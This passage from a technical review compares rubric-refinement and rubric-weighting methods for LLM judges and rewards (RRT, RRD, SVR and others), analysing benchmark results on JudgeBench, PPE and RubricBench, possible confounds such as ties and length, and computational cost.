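where $z_i$ is the answer's quality and $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve, which rises from 0 to 1. As in CalibratedRubric, $b_j$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a_j$ its slope, which Yazdani and colleagues call discrimination. A small neural network predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the prompt and the wording of the criterion, and new verdicts update it during training. The reward is the most probable value of $z_i$, given the verdicts and a starting assumption that quality follows a bell curve around zero.

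For example, take two criteria with a discrimination of 1 and difficulties of 0 and 1:

| Criteria satisfied | Fraction satisfied | RRT's estimate of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.04 |
| Only the harder one | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Only the easier one | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.59 |

Unexpected verdicts have the most influence on the estimate of an answer's quality. If an answer has a 10% chance of satisfying a criterion, a pass moves the estimate nine times as much as a failure. The weight of a verdict therefore depends on the quality of the answer. Yazdani and colleagues prove that when criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set of weights is best at every level of quality.

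RRT and RRD are both meant to raise the signal-to-noise ratio, but they use different assumptions in place of the missing information. RRD measures correlations and treats all the criteria as equally informative after whitening. RRT estimates how informative each criterion is and assumes that verdicts are independent once quality is known, so it attributes all correlation to quality.

These assumptions lead to very different weights in the earlier example, where two criteria have a correlation of 0.8 and the third is unrelated to them. Whitened-uniform weights favour the third because it adds something new. A model with a single measure of quality, fitted to the same verdicts, would give the third very little influence because it seems unrelated to what the others measure. Whitened-uniform weights are better if the first two criteria are paraphrases, while the single-measure model is better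 if they are distinct signs of a good answer. We can't tell which is the case from the verdicts alone.

Yazdani and colleagues tested their assumption on 48 answers per prompt. A single quality score accounted for 73 to 85% of the dependence between pairs of criteria, and most of the rest was between criteria with similar wording. This supports RRT's treatment of correlation, but the shared factor could be something other than quality, such as length, if most criteria reward longer answers. RRT also counts a paraphrased criterion as new evidence, so it still needs a rubric without duplicates.

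Discrimination, the part of the model closest to a weight, added very little in one test. The researchers hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the others. When discrimination varied by criterion, the predictions ranked a random pass above a random failure 79.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% when it was the same for every criterion. Most of the predictive power came from how difficult each criterion was and how well the answer did on the rest.

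The researchers then trained three policies with RRT's estimates as rewards and compared them with policies trained on ordinary weighted sums. These are the average percentages of criteria satisfied on four datasets:

| Policy | Weighted sum | RRT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 73.4% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 59.4% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.7% | 53.8% |

The gain of 1.7 points could be partly chance, because only the first policy improved and each result comes from a single training run. When the researchers set the difficulties from observed pass rates and gave every criterion the same discrimination, the first policy did at most about 0.2 points better than with the weighted sum. Most of the gain came from predicting both parameters from the text. This is another reason to doubt weights calculated from a handful of responses, although RRT uses pass rates to estimate difficulty,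 whereas RRD needs correlations, which are harder to measure.

RRT had a clearer effect on length. Its policies produced shorter answers than policies trained on weighted sums in all 12 combinations of policy and dataset.

How well RRT resists judging errors depends on where the errors occur. Yazdani and colleagues deliberately changed some verdicts and measured how closely the resulting training signal matched the one from clean verdicts, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. When the errors affected only 30% of the criteria, RRT scored 5.1 points higher than a simple count of satisfied criteria. It scored 0.8 points lower than the count when the errors affected all criteria equally, and 1.2 points lower when the judge was too lenient towards longer answers.

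## Does refinement make a judge more accurate?

Shen and colleagues tested RRD on two collections of response pairs, JudgeBench and PPE. The largest gain was on JudgeBench, where GPT-4o chose the better response in 55.6% of pairs without a rubric and 73.3% with RRD. Most of that 17.7-point gain comes from showing sampled responses to the proposer, which happens before the loop starts. The PPE results are better evidence that the loop itself helps.

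### Correct answers and preferred answers

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from 350 pairs of answers to questions on knowledge (154), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and coding (42). They had GPT-4o answer difficult exam and contest questions several times, checked the answers against the known solutions, and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer, both by GPT-4o, so a judge can't favour one model's style.

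This design puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage as a judge, because the benchmark contains only questions that it cannot answer reliably. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. A model's accuracy as a judge is also close to its accuracy in solving the questions. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly.

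Tan and colleagues show the judge each pair twice, once in each order, and count contradictory verdicts as errors. A judge that guesses at random each time would score only 25%. RRD's judge sees one response at a time, so order cannot affect its choice. If Shen and colleagues used Tan and colleagues' method to score the judge without a rubric, some of the improvement comes from eliminating contradictions.

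PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) measures agreement with people. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) took 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The pairs include answers from 20 models and votes from 6,120 people. Shen and colleagues used about 10,200 pairs, probably after excluding ties, as Frick and colleagues do when they calculate accuracy.

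PPE is closer to RRD's stated purpose of judging open-ended answers. It also has a separate correctness section, with more than 12,000 pairs from exam, mathematics, coding and instruction-following benchmarks. Shen and colleagues didn't use that section, although it would have given a much larger test of correctness than JudgeBench.

### The results

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B each served as both proposer and judge. The baselines are a judge with no rubric, a one-pass rubric written from the prompt alone, a one-pass rubric written with sampled responses in view, and Chasing the Tail, an earlier method that refines rubrics iteratively. These are the percentages of pairs judged correctly:

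| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | Llama, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 57.4 | 67.1 | 66.9 |
| One-pass, prompt alone | 42.9 | 41.5 | 55.2 | 56.7 |
| One-pass, with sampled responses | 66.8 | 56.0 | 64.7 | 65.9 |
| Chasing the Tail | 67.6 | 56.9 | 66.4 | 66.3 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 61.1 | 71.2 | 68.2 |
| RRD, weights assigned by a model | 72.4 | 63.5 | 72.6 | 69.7 |
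| RRD, whitened-uniform weights | 73.3 | 64.8 | 73.7 | 70.9 |

RRD did better than every baseline in all four columns, whichever weights it used. (The paper's text gives Llama's gain on JudgeBench as 6.6 points, but the table gives 7.4. The smaller figure is GPT-4o's gain on PPE.)

Some of the JudgeBench scores, including 55.6% and 73.3%, don't correspond to a whole number of pairs out of 350. Shen and colleagues don't explain why, but the scores could be averages over several runs or include partial credit for ties.

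### Breaking down the gain

The next table divides the total improvement into steps, in percentage points:

| Step | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | Llama, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a one-pass rubric from the prompt alone | −12.7 | −15.9 | −11.9 | −10.2 |
| Show the proposer sampled responses | +23.9 | +14.5 | +9.5 | +9.2 |
| Run the loop, with equal weights | +3.2 | +5.1 | +6.5 | +2.3 |
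| Switch to whitened-uniform weights | +3.3 | +3.7 | +2.5 | +2.7 |
| Total | +17.7 | +7.4 | +6.6 | +4.0 |

With GPT-4o on JudgeBench, using a rubric written in one pass with sampled responses in view improves accuracy by 11.2 points over using no rubric. The refinement loop and the weights add another 6.5 points, so the one-pass rubric accounts for almost two thirds of the total 17.7-point gain.

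In the other three columns, accuracy is slightly lower with the same kind of one-pass rubric than with no rubric, but the loop raises it above the no-rubric level even with equal weights. On PPE, GPT-4o scores 67.1% without a rubric, 64.7% with the one-pass rubric, and 71.2% after the loop.

How much the loop itself contributed is uncertain because Shen and colleagues don't say how they weighted the one-pass rubrics. If they used equal weights, the loop added 3.2 points for GPT-4o on JudgeBench and 6.5 on PPE. If a model assigned the weights, the fair comparison is with the version of RRD that also uses model-assigned weights, and the loop added 5.6 points on JudgeBench and 7.9 on PPE.

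The RRD experiments also never applied whitened-uniform weights to a one-pass rubric, so some of the final step's gain might be available without the loop. Weighting can help even without refining the criteria. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges compare responses on 87 fixed attributes, such as clarity and level of detail, then learned weights for those attributes from labelled examples. Average agreement with the correct labels was 72.0%, compared with 66.5% for the judges' own overall verdicts. RRD has no labels to learn from, so its weights would probably help less.

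### How much could be chance?

For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ pairs, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy, this is 4.8 points for JudgeBench's 350 pairs and 0.9 points for PPE's 10,200.

Two methods can be compared more precisely when tested on the same pairs, because only pairs that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. The loop's 3.2-point gain on JudgeBench is a net difference of about 11 pairs. It would exceed the margin of error only if the two rubrics had different results on fewer than about 9% of pairs, which seems unlikely when one has about 7 criteria and the other about 20. The combined 6.5-point gain from the loop and the weights would exceed it if results differed on fewer than about 39% of pairs, which is much more plausible.

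On PPE, the loop's 6.5-point difference corresponds to a net difference of more than 600 pairs, far beyond chance. Llama's 2.3-point difference, about 235 pairs, also exceeds the margin of error. Chance is therefore not a serious concern for the PPE results, although it is for the individual steps on JudgeBench.

Part of the gain on PPE may have another explanation. RRD discards criteria that favour Llama3-8B's answer over GPT-4o's, and versions of both models are among the 20 in PPE. If every pairing is equally common, at least one of the two appears in about a fifth of the pairs. More generally, a filter that favours stronger models should help to predict votes between models of different strength. This signal is legitimate because people usually do prefer the stronger model's answer, but it is less useful when the same model wrote both answers.

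### Why would a rubric do worse than guessing?

With rubrics written from the prompt alone, the two judges scored 42.9% and 41.5% on JudgeBench, below the 50% expected from random guessing. One possible reason is that GPT-4o has to work out what a correct answer looks like before it can write useful criteria. It often gets these questions wrong, and a criterion based on a wrong solution favours the wrong answer.

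Ties are another possible reason. Shen and colleagues define the preferred response as the one with the strictly higher score, but don't say what happens when the scores are equal. Ties are common when a short rubric has equal weights, and each tie would count as an error if the judge had to name a winner.

Suppose the criteria are useless. Each separates the two responses in 40% of pairs, independently of the others, and favours the correct one only half the time:

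| Rubric | Ties | Accuracy if ties count as errors |
|---|---|---|
| 7 criteria, equal weights | 24% | 38% |
| 20 criteria, equal weights | 14% | 43% |
| 20 criteria, weights that almost never produce equal totals | about 0% | about 50% |

Accuracy rises by 12 points in this example even though the criteria contain no information about which answer is correct. Longer rubrics and uneven weights could therefore improve measured accuracy just by breaking ties.

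RRD's results fit this explanation, although they don't prove it. Equal weights should produce the most ties, model-assigned weights fewer, and whitened-uniform weights almost none. Accuracy rises in that order in all four columns of the results. Shen and colleagues attribute the rise to the correction for correlated criteria. Counting every tie as half correct would show how much of the rise remains.

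Li and colleagues think scoring each response separately is poorly suited to choosing between two, so the judge in CriterAlign compares both pieces of code under each criterion.

### Do Gemini's samples supply the answers?

Shen and colleagues repeated the JudgeBench test with sampled responses from sources other than the usual mixture of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o was again the proposer and judge:

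| Source of sampled responses | Equal weights | Model-assigned weights | Whitened-uniform weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro only | 66.6 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o only | 57.4 | 61.4 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3 | 60.0 | 60.3 |

Without Gemini's responses, accuracy falls by 11 points, and the complete method does worse than a one-pass rubric written using both models' responses (66.8%). With equal weights and only its own responses, GPT-4o gains just 1.8 points over using no rubric.

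Shen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o benefits from seeing a different style of reasoning, and that strong responses make coarse criteria easier to recognize. Gemini's responses alone work almost as well as the mixture, so variety can't be the main reason. A simpler explanation is that Gemini solves more of the questions, and its solutions end up in the criteria.

RRD's judging procedure makes this likely. The judge doesn't receive the user's question and may not use outside knowledge, so it can recognize a correct answer only if the criteria include facts that identify one.

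In the malicious prosecution case from JudgeBench, for example, the initial rubric already includes a criterion about reputation evidence being admissible "when character is directly at issue". Only one of the ten options gives this reason, in almost the same words. A response that chose that option would probably satisfy the criterion, even though the criterion does not include the option's letter.

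More recent tests on the same 350 pairs also show the value of a stronger model's answer. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of options without writing text. Checklists changed their accuracy by between −3.2 and +4.1 points. The model that wrote the questions for each prompt was told not to solve the problem. With one short reference answer from GPT-5.6, eleven of the 14 models reached 90.3 to 93.4% accuracy. Kev-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, scored 66.6% on its own, 68.3% with a checklist and 88.0% with the reference answer.

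The results for Llama-3.1-405B are harder to explain this way. It had responses from the same two models when it wrote its one-pass rubrics, but it reached only 56.0%, compared with 66.8% for GPT-4o. Having a correct answer among the samples evidently isn't enough, because the proposer also has to recognize it and turn it into criteria the judge can apply.

A direct test would be to give the judge the most common final answer among the eight sampled responses instead of a rubric. If the judge's accuracy were close to 73%, the criteria would add little beyond that answer. Shen and colleagues do not report this test.

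Judging with a stronger model's knowledge is reasonable, but it only works when a stronger model is available. That knowledge is also less likely to explain the results on PPE, where the labels are human preferences and many prompts have no single correct answer.

### The stopping threshold and the missing tests

Shen and colleagues tried four limits on the number of rejected proposals, again on JudgeBench:

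| Rejections allowed | Equal weights | Model-assigned weights | Whitened-uniform weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68.6 | 69.7 | 71.4 |
| 10 | 67.4 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| 15 | 70.0 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| 20 | 66.3 | 67.1 | 73.1 |

They used 15 in all their experiments, and it scored highest of the four settings with every type of weight. But they compared the settings on the same 350 pairs they used for the main results. Choosing a setting by its test score tends to exaggerate accuracy, because the best result is often partly lucky.

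With whitened-uniform weights, the effect is probably small, since the average over the four limits is 72.5%. With equal weights, the average is 68.1%, only 1.3 points above the one-pass rubric with sampled responses. At a limit of 20, the loop does slightly worse than that rubric. The PPE results don't have this problem if the researchers chose the limit on JudgeBench alone.

Shen and colleagues don't remove the filters one at a time, so they can't show whether the improvement comes from splitting criteria, from removing overlapping or conflicting ones, or from the comparison with a weaker model. They also don't test other splitting thresholds or numbers of sampled responses. Testing splitting without filtering would be especially useful, because the filters could be discarding as many good criteria as bad ones.

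When Sun and colleagues reproduced RRD on another benchmark with a different judge model, RRD scored 57.6%, compared with 59.0% for a one-pass rubric.

### Judges since GPT-4o

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B both date from 2024, and newer judges do far better on JudgeBench without a rubric. In Tan and colleagues' own tests, o3-mini, an early reasoning model, had already reached 80.9%. Subramanian's results from November 2026 are for the same 350 pairs:

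| Judge, without a rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 65.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 93.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% |

These scores aren't exactly comparable with the earlier ones, because Subramanian averaged the results from the two orders instead of counting contradictory verdicts as errors, and tested Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning in only one order. Still, letting this 4-billion-parameter model reason before answering raised its accuracy by 18.4 points, slightly more than RRD's gain for GPT-4o, and took it well past RRD's best result.

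In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), Li, Miao and colleagues compared 17 judges. GPT-6 Astra tied for the best result on these pairs, which Subramanian reports as 93.1%. Human reviewers, who didn't know which judge had given which verdict, agreed with GPT-6 on 57 of 69 disputed JudgeBench items.

The best judges now have only 5 to 7 points left to gain on JudgeBench, and checklists may not help them improve further. On LLMBar, a test of instruction following, checklists raised the accuracy of four of Subramanian's weaker decision models by 8 to 17 points but produced no significant improvement for the five strongest.

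A more capable judge doesn't necessarily predict human preferences much better. On 313 pairs with human votes from MT-Bench, an older benchmark of conversations, Qwen3.5-4B without reasoning agreed with people 81.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 without reasoning 83.1%, although the same two models are almost 19 points apart on JudgeBench. Better criteria could still help a current judge with preferences like those in PPE, but Shen and colleagues' results cover only the two older judges.

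## How does the loop compare with other ways of refining rubrics, and what does it cost?

Sun and colleagues reproduced RRD as a baseline for their own method and found that it did slightly worse than a one-pass rubric. They used 1,147 difficult response pairs from the benchmark in *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model, served as both proposer and judge. It chose the preferred response in 57.6% of pairs with RRD, 59.0% with a one-pass rubric and 55.2% with no rubric. With human-written criteria, it reached 83.1%.

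### Pairs chosen to mislead a judge

Zhang and colleagues took pairs from existing collections, including PPE and HelpSteer3, and kept those that met at least one of three conditions:

- The instruction had several requirements, some of them unstated.
- The rejected response looked better on the surface because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had better formatting or sounded more confident.
- The reasoning contained errors that the final answer didn't reveal.

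Two annotators then wrote criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most of the final rubrics have four to six criteria.

This selection pushed some judges well below chance. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-v3.2 chose the preferred response in 38.8% of pairs. With criteria it had written itself, it reached 57.8%, still less than the 61.2% it would have scored by reversing all its verdicts made without a rubric. RubricBench scores are therefore a good measure of how well a judge resists superficial qualities, but a weaker measure of how it would do on ordinary prompts.

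In one example, a user asks for Java code that converts SQL database queries into MongoDB queries and handles every case. The human-written rubric requires the response to say that this is unrealistic and to define which cases it supports. A model-written rubric instead requires full coverage and particular software libraries, so it favours the response that falsely claims to handle every case. RRD could easily produce the same flawed rubric, because its proposer looks for differences among the sampled responses. If all eight responses attempt a complete converter, comparing them won't reveal the missing criterion.

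A few good criteria help much more than many poor ones. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with two randomly chosen human criteria per prompt and 85.3% with eight. Zhang and colleagues also had models revise their own rubrics over several steps, a simpler procedure than RRD. The extra steps made almost no difference to Gemini's accuracy, which went from 58.0% to 58.6% and then 58.2%.

### The reproduction by domain

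These are the percentages of pairs that GPT-OSS-120B judged correctly in Sun and colleagues' tests:

| Domain | Share of pairs | No rubric | One-pass rubric | RRD | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 36.5% | 44.6 | 54.7 | 65.3 | 80.6 |
| Code | 23.9% | 58.7 | 59.0 | 53.8 | 86.4 |
| Science and mathematics | 23.8% | 60.8 | 64.4 | 56.8 | 83.6 |
| Instruction following | 8.8% | 69.4 | 69.4 | 64.0 | 85.5 |
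| Safety | 7.0% | 60.0 | 48.8 | 52.8 | 92.5 |
| Reported total | 100% | 55.2 | 59.0 | 57.6 | 83.1 |

RRD scored 10.6 points higher than the one-pass rubric on chat but lower on science, code and instruction following. The chat result is consistent with Shen and colleagues' finding that the loop helps on PPE's chatbot conversations.

However, the RRD column contains an error. Weighting its domain scores by each domain's share of pairs gives a total of 59.5%, not the reported 57.6%. The same calculation comes within about 0.1 points of the reported totals for no rubric and the one-pass rubric, but is off by 0.9 points for the human rubric. The reported RRD total is probably correct, since an appendix repeats it as 57.63%, which matches a whole number of pairs (661 of 1,147). Even if the whole error is in RRD's chat score, the true chat score would be about 60%, still 5 points above the one-pass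 rubric.

The overall difference of 1.4 points is about 16 pairs. It would exceed the margin of error only if the two methods gave different results on fewer than about 6% of pairs, but the domain scores imply that they differed on at least 7%. The reproduction therefore doesn't establish that RRD is worse than a one-pass rubric, but it does show that RRD closed almost none of the 24-point gap between one-pass and human rubrics.

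### An uneven comparison

Sun and colleagues were promoting a competing method and had to work without the original code. Some of their choices also put RRD at a disadvantage.

With the one-pass rubric, the judge saw both responses together, compared them on each criterion and then named an overall winner. With RRD, it judged the responses separately, as the original method requires. When Sun and colleagues switched their own method from joint to separate judging, its accuracy fell by 3.1 points. A loss that large would be enough to explain why RRD finished behind. The test is a reasonable comparison of two complete systems, but to isolate the value of refining the criteria, the judge would have to apply both rubrics in the same way.

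Rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points in Shen and colleagues' tests but raised it by 3.8 points in this test. The models and pairs differ, but part of the harm in the original tests may have come from adding up separate verdicts rather than from the criteria themselves.

GPT-OSS-120B was also limited to 256 tokens (word fragments) for each RRD verdict, but could use up to 8,192 to compare two responses under a rubric. If its reasoning counted towards the 256-token limit, some verdicts may have been cut short.

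Qwen3-8B may also have been too strong to serve as the weak reference model. It is newer than Llama3-8B, can reason before answering and may match GPT-4o on mathematics and code. If it does, the check would reject sound criteria largely at random. For example, if each model independently passes a sound criterion 60% of the time, a single comparison rejects it 24% of the time. These rejections would also bring the loop to its limit of 15 sooner, which could help explain why the rubrics had about 10 criteria instead of 20.

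Unlike in the original tests, the judge here compared two responses directly when their scores were equal or no criteria survived, so ties didn't automatically count as errors. If RRD's original gains came partly from breaking ties, that part would disappear.

Results on RubricBench also depend heavily on the instructions given to the judge. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 40.2% to 46.7% when it used its own criteria, while Sun and colleagues found that it fell from 56.1% to 51.8%. Because changing the instructions can shift accuracy by 16 points, a 1.4-point difference between two methods means little.

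### RRD in other researchers' tests

Tkachenko and colleagues also ran RRD, with GPT-5.1 as proposer and GPT-5 mini as judge, to compare it with their own method, Rubricon. On RubricBench, they counted only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. On four benchmarks, they measured each method's rank correlation with expert rubrics.

| Test | RRD | Unrefined rubrics | Researchers' own method |
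|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench, Sun and colleagues | 57.6% | 59.0% | 82.8% |
| RubricBench, clear score differences only, Tkachenko and colleagues | 58.7% | Not reported | 59.8% |
| Average rank correlation with expert rubrics, Tkachenko and colleagues | 0.393 | 0.359 | 0.428 |

The last row is good evidence for RRD because it comes from researchers with no interest in making RRD look better. The unrefined rubrics are Rubricon's first drafts, which GPT-5.1 also wrote with sampled responses in view. RRD came second overall, well ahead of a coding agent that could build rubrics by any method (0.318). But the drafts used different instructions and weights from RRD's, so the 0.034 difference between them doesn't isolate the effect of the loop. The average is also imprecise because one of the four benchmarks has only 28 tasks.

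The material given to the proposer again made a large difference. RRD had its highest correlation, 0.497, on legal and financial tasks for which it received an expert's step-by-step reasoning. When Tkachenko and colleagues gave the same reasoning and sampled responses to QSRG, a separate rubric generator, its correlation on those tasks rose from 0.226 to 0.353.

RRD scores a little under 60% on RubricBench in both tests, as do most methods that don't learn from labelled preferences. In Tkachenko and colleagues' tests, the coding agent reached 59.3%, and the best method led RRD by only 1.1 points, less than the standard error of either score. RubricBench is evidently hard for all of these methods, but it does little to show which is best.

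Results on code are less favourable to scoring each response separately, as RRD does. Li and colleagues, who developed CriterAlign, adapted existing methods that score this way to a benchmark of human preferences between programs. These methods were less accurate than the same judge with no criteria, which reached 60.4%. Comparing the programs directly on each criterion and using guidance drawn from human votes raised accuracy to 66.3%.

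Qian and colleagues didn't run RRD's loop, but their JudgeBench results allow a rough comparison. With Llama-3.1-405B as judge, their method, ARTS-Hybrid, scored 69.7%, compared with 64.8% for RRD in Shen and colleagues' paper. Qian and colleagues' scores for their three simpler baselines exactly match those in Shen and colleagues' paper, so they probably come from it. The ARTS-Hybrid and RRD scores still aren't directly comparable, because ARTS-Hybrid's criteria came from a newer proposer, GLM-4.7-Flash.

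### The cost of building a rubric

Sun and colleagues recorded how many model calls RRD needed to build rubrics for all 1,147 prompts. Per prompt, the averages are:

| Step | Calls |
|---|---|
| Write the sampled responses | 8 |
| Propose the initial rubric | 1 |
| Split coarse criteria | 12.2 |
| Give verdicts on the sampled responses | 238.2 |
| Total | 259.4 |

The 238 verdicts are enough to test about 30 criteria on eight responses each. Only about 10 criteria remained at the end, so roughly two thirds of the verdicts were on criteria that the loop later rejected or replaced.

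The true total is higher because this count leaves out the filters. If each of the 24 criteria produced by splitting needed an overlap check, a conflict check and two verdicts for the comparison with a weaker model, the filters would add 96 calls.

Grading a pair of responses then takes about 21 more verdicts, one for each criterion on each response. A judge without a rubric needs one call per pair, and the one-pass method needs two, one to write the rubric and one to apply it. If each prompt comes with only one pair, RRD makes more than 90% of its calls before grading starts.

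The number of calls needed to build a rubric matters less when many responses share a prompt. A benchmark developer can build each rubric once and use it for every new model. In reinforcement fine-tuning with eight answers per prompt, a rubric of 10 criteria needs about 83 verdicts each time the prompt comes up, so building it takes as many calls as using it three times. The initial total is still large, because at this rate, building rubrics for the 4,000 prompts that Shen and colleagues used in training would take about a million calls.

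For a verdict, the model reads one response and one criterion and returns a single word, but it has to generate much more text to write a response or split a criterion. Developers could also combine calls. If the judge gave all its verdicts on a response in one call per round, eight responses and four rounds (the initial one and up to three rounds of splits) would take 32 calls instead of 238, but one verdict might influence the next. CriterAlign already combines calls in its refinement stage, where a single call splits all the criteria that failed to separate the two programs, and two more check the results for overlap and conflict.

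Refining a rubric only where there is evidence of a fault saves more model requests. Hasanbeig and colleagues report that building a RubricCraft rubric takes an average of 13.9 requests per task. Their checks accepted 80% of initial rubrics without repair and 99% after at most two repairs. RubricCraft's spreadsheet tasks may need less revision than open-ended ones, and a single request may do more work than one of RRD's verdicts, but RRD's count is almost twenty times as high. Malaquias Junior and colleagues skipped the loop altogether in Prosa.

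### Learning criteria from labelled preferences

Sun and colleagues' own method, Support Vector Rubrics (SVR), doesn't write a new rubric for each prompt. It learns a shared bank of criteria from 36,591 examples in HelpSteer3, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Training takes three rounds:

1. A language model compares the two responses in each example and proposes criteria on which the preferred one does better.
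2. A program learns which criteria suit which prompts and how much weight each deserves, then removes duplicates and criteria that contribute little.
3. The program identifies the examples that it still ranks wrongly or by a narrow margin. For each one, a language model writes another response that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one.
4. The language model proposes new criteria from these difficult cases, and the next round begins.

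The name comes from support vector machines, which classify data by finding a boundary and depend mainly on the examples closest to it. The score for a prompt $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$ is

$$F(x,A,B)=\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,w_i\,z_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $\alpha_i(x)$ is its relevance to the prompt. The comparison $z_i$ starts at 1 if only $A$ passes, −1 if only $B$ passes and 0 if their verdicts match. The judge also says which response is better on that criterion, which adds or subtracts 0.25. A positive total favours $A$.

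Suppose $A$ is a short sales email and $B$ is a long one. On "contains only what the user asked for", only $A$ passes and the judge prefers it, so $z$ is 1.25. On "supports its claims with evidence", both pass but the judge prefers $B$, so $z$ is −0.25. If both criteria have a relevance of 0.5 and weights of 2 and 1 respectively, the total is 1.25 − 0.125 = 1.125, so the short email wins.

The finished bank has 1,024 criteria, and the judge uses the six most relevant to each prompt. Training took about 20 GPU-hours, and judging each pair then takes only one call. The 20 hours don't include collecting the human preferences, and RRD doesn't need them.

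SVR scored 82.8% on RubricBench, almost the same as human rubrics. Sun and colleagues then changed one part at a time:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 82.8% |
| No penalty for using similar criteria together | 81.1% |
| Responses judged separately | 79.7% |
| No artificially written poor responses | 79.0% |
| New criteria from all pairs, not just difficult ones | 77.6% |
| Criteria that describe a good response instead of a difference | 73.5% |
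| Equal weights for the selected criteria | 64.3% |

Learned weights matter most in SVR. Without them, SVR is only 5.3 points better than a one-pass rubric. RRD has no labels, so it cannot learn such weights.

There are reasons to doubt that SVR has learned to write rubrics as good as people's. It scored 81.5% with only one criterion per prompt, well above the 75.4% that Gemini 3 Flash scored with two human criteria written for each prompt. Science, mathematics and code make up almost half of RubricBench, and SVR scored over 82% on each of these domains. Yet of its roughly 45,700 selections, only 2 were criteria specific to science and 32 were criteria specific to code. General criteria must therefore account for nearly all of its success on technical questions.

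SVR's mistakes also overlap little with those of human rubrics. Each method misjudged about 195 pairs, but only 42 were the same. Independent errors would overlap on about 33 pairs on average. Two methods that both measure quality would normally fail on many of the same difficult pairs.

One possible explanation is that SVR has learned a regularity in the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept many pairs in which the rejected response was longer or looked more polished, so a general criterion that penalizes unrequested material could predict many of the labels. On three other preference benchmarks without this selection, SVR averaged 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for the same judge without a rubric. Measuring how often the preferred response is the shorter one would show how much of the RubricBench result a preference for brevity could explain.

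HelpSteer3 is also one of the sources of RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared long runs of text with their test sets, which should prevent direct copying. The remaining examples may still resemble the test sets in their prompts and annotators' preferences. RRD had no training on similar examples, so the 25-point difference between the two methods is partly due to relevant labelled data.

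Auto-Rubric (2025) also starts from labelled preferences. It proposes criteria, tests them on the labels, revises those that fail, and then reduces the full set of criteria to a core set for each domain. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with Gemini 3 Flash, it scored 56.8%, compared with 56.4% for the judge alone. Its rubrics averaged 13 criteria but covered only 40% of the requirements in the human rubrics. Zhang and colleagues list it among methods that generate criteria by prompting, so they may have tested it without the labelled examples it is designed to use.

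HD-Eval (2024), an earlier method, also combines splitting with pruning. It breaks an evaluation task into a hierarchy of criteria, uses human ratings to estimate how much each criterion matters, then removes the unimportant ones and splits the important ones further. RRD splits a criterion when many responses pass it, even if it has little to do with what people value. HD-Eval avoids that problem, but it needs human ratings for the task.

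### Refinement without preference labels

Chasing the Tail looks for criteria that separate strong, diverse responses from one another. As training improves a policy, more of its answers become good, and a reward that can't rank good answers gives it little guidance. Tkachenko and colleagues describe the focus on strong responses as a way to keep the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward. When Shen and colleagues tested the method as a baseline for judging, it gained at most 1.7 points over a one-pass rubric.

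RubricHub, a collection of generated rubrics, combines criteria from several models and compares high-quality responses. Like RRD, it moves from broad criteria to narrower ones. Using several models could reveal requirements that a single model overlooks. *Many Voices, One Reward* gets variety from a single model by giving it several roles. Neither approach depends on eight sampled responses happening to differ in the right respect, but if all the models used overlook the same requirement, the rubric will still omit it.

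These alternatives raise the question of whether splitting finds anything that simply asking for more criteria would not. Qian and colleagues compared rubrics that a model built as a tree, by repeated splitting, with flat lists written in one step. They also generated several flat lists per prompt, to match the number of calls that the tree needed. Two judges then estimated the share of expert criteria that each rubric covered:

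| Judge | One flat list | Average of several flat lists | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.2% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 42.1% | 41.1% | 43.9% |

The tree did best, but the control isn't adequate. Averaging the coverage of several lists doesn't use the extra calls to improve any list, because each is still scored separately. Merging the lists and removing duplicates would have been a fairer control. The average should also be close to the result for one list, yet with DeepSeek as judge the two differ by 4.6 points. If ordinary variation can be that large, the tree's 0.6-point advantage with the same judge is no evidence that splitting helps.

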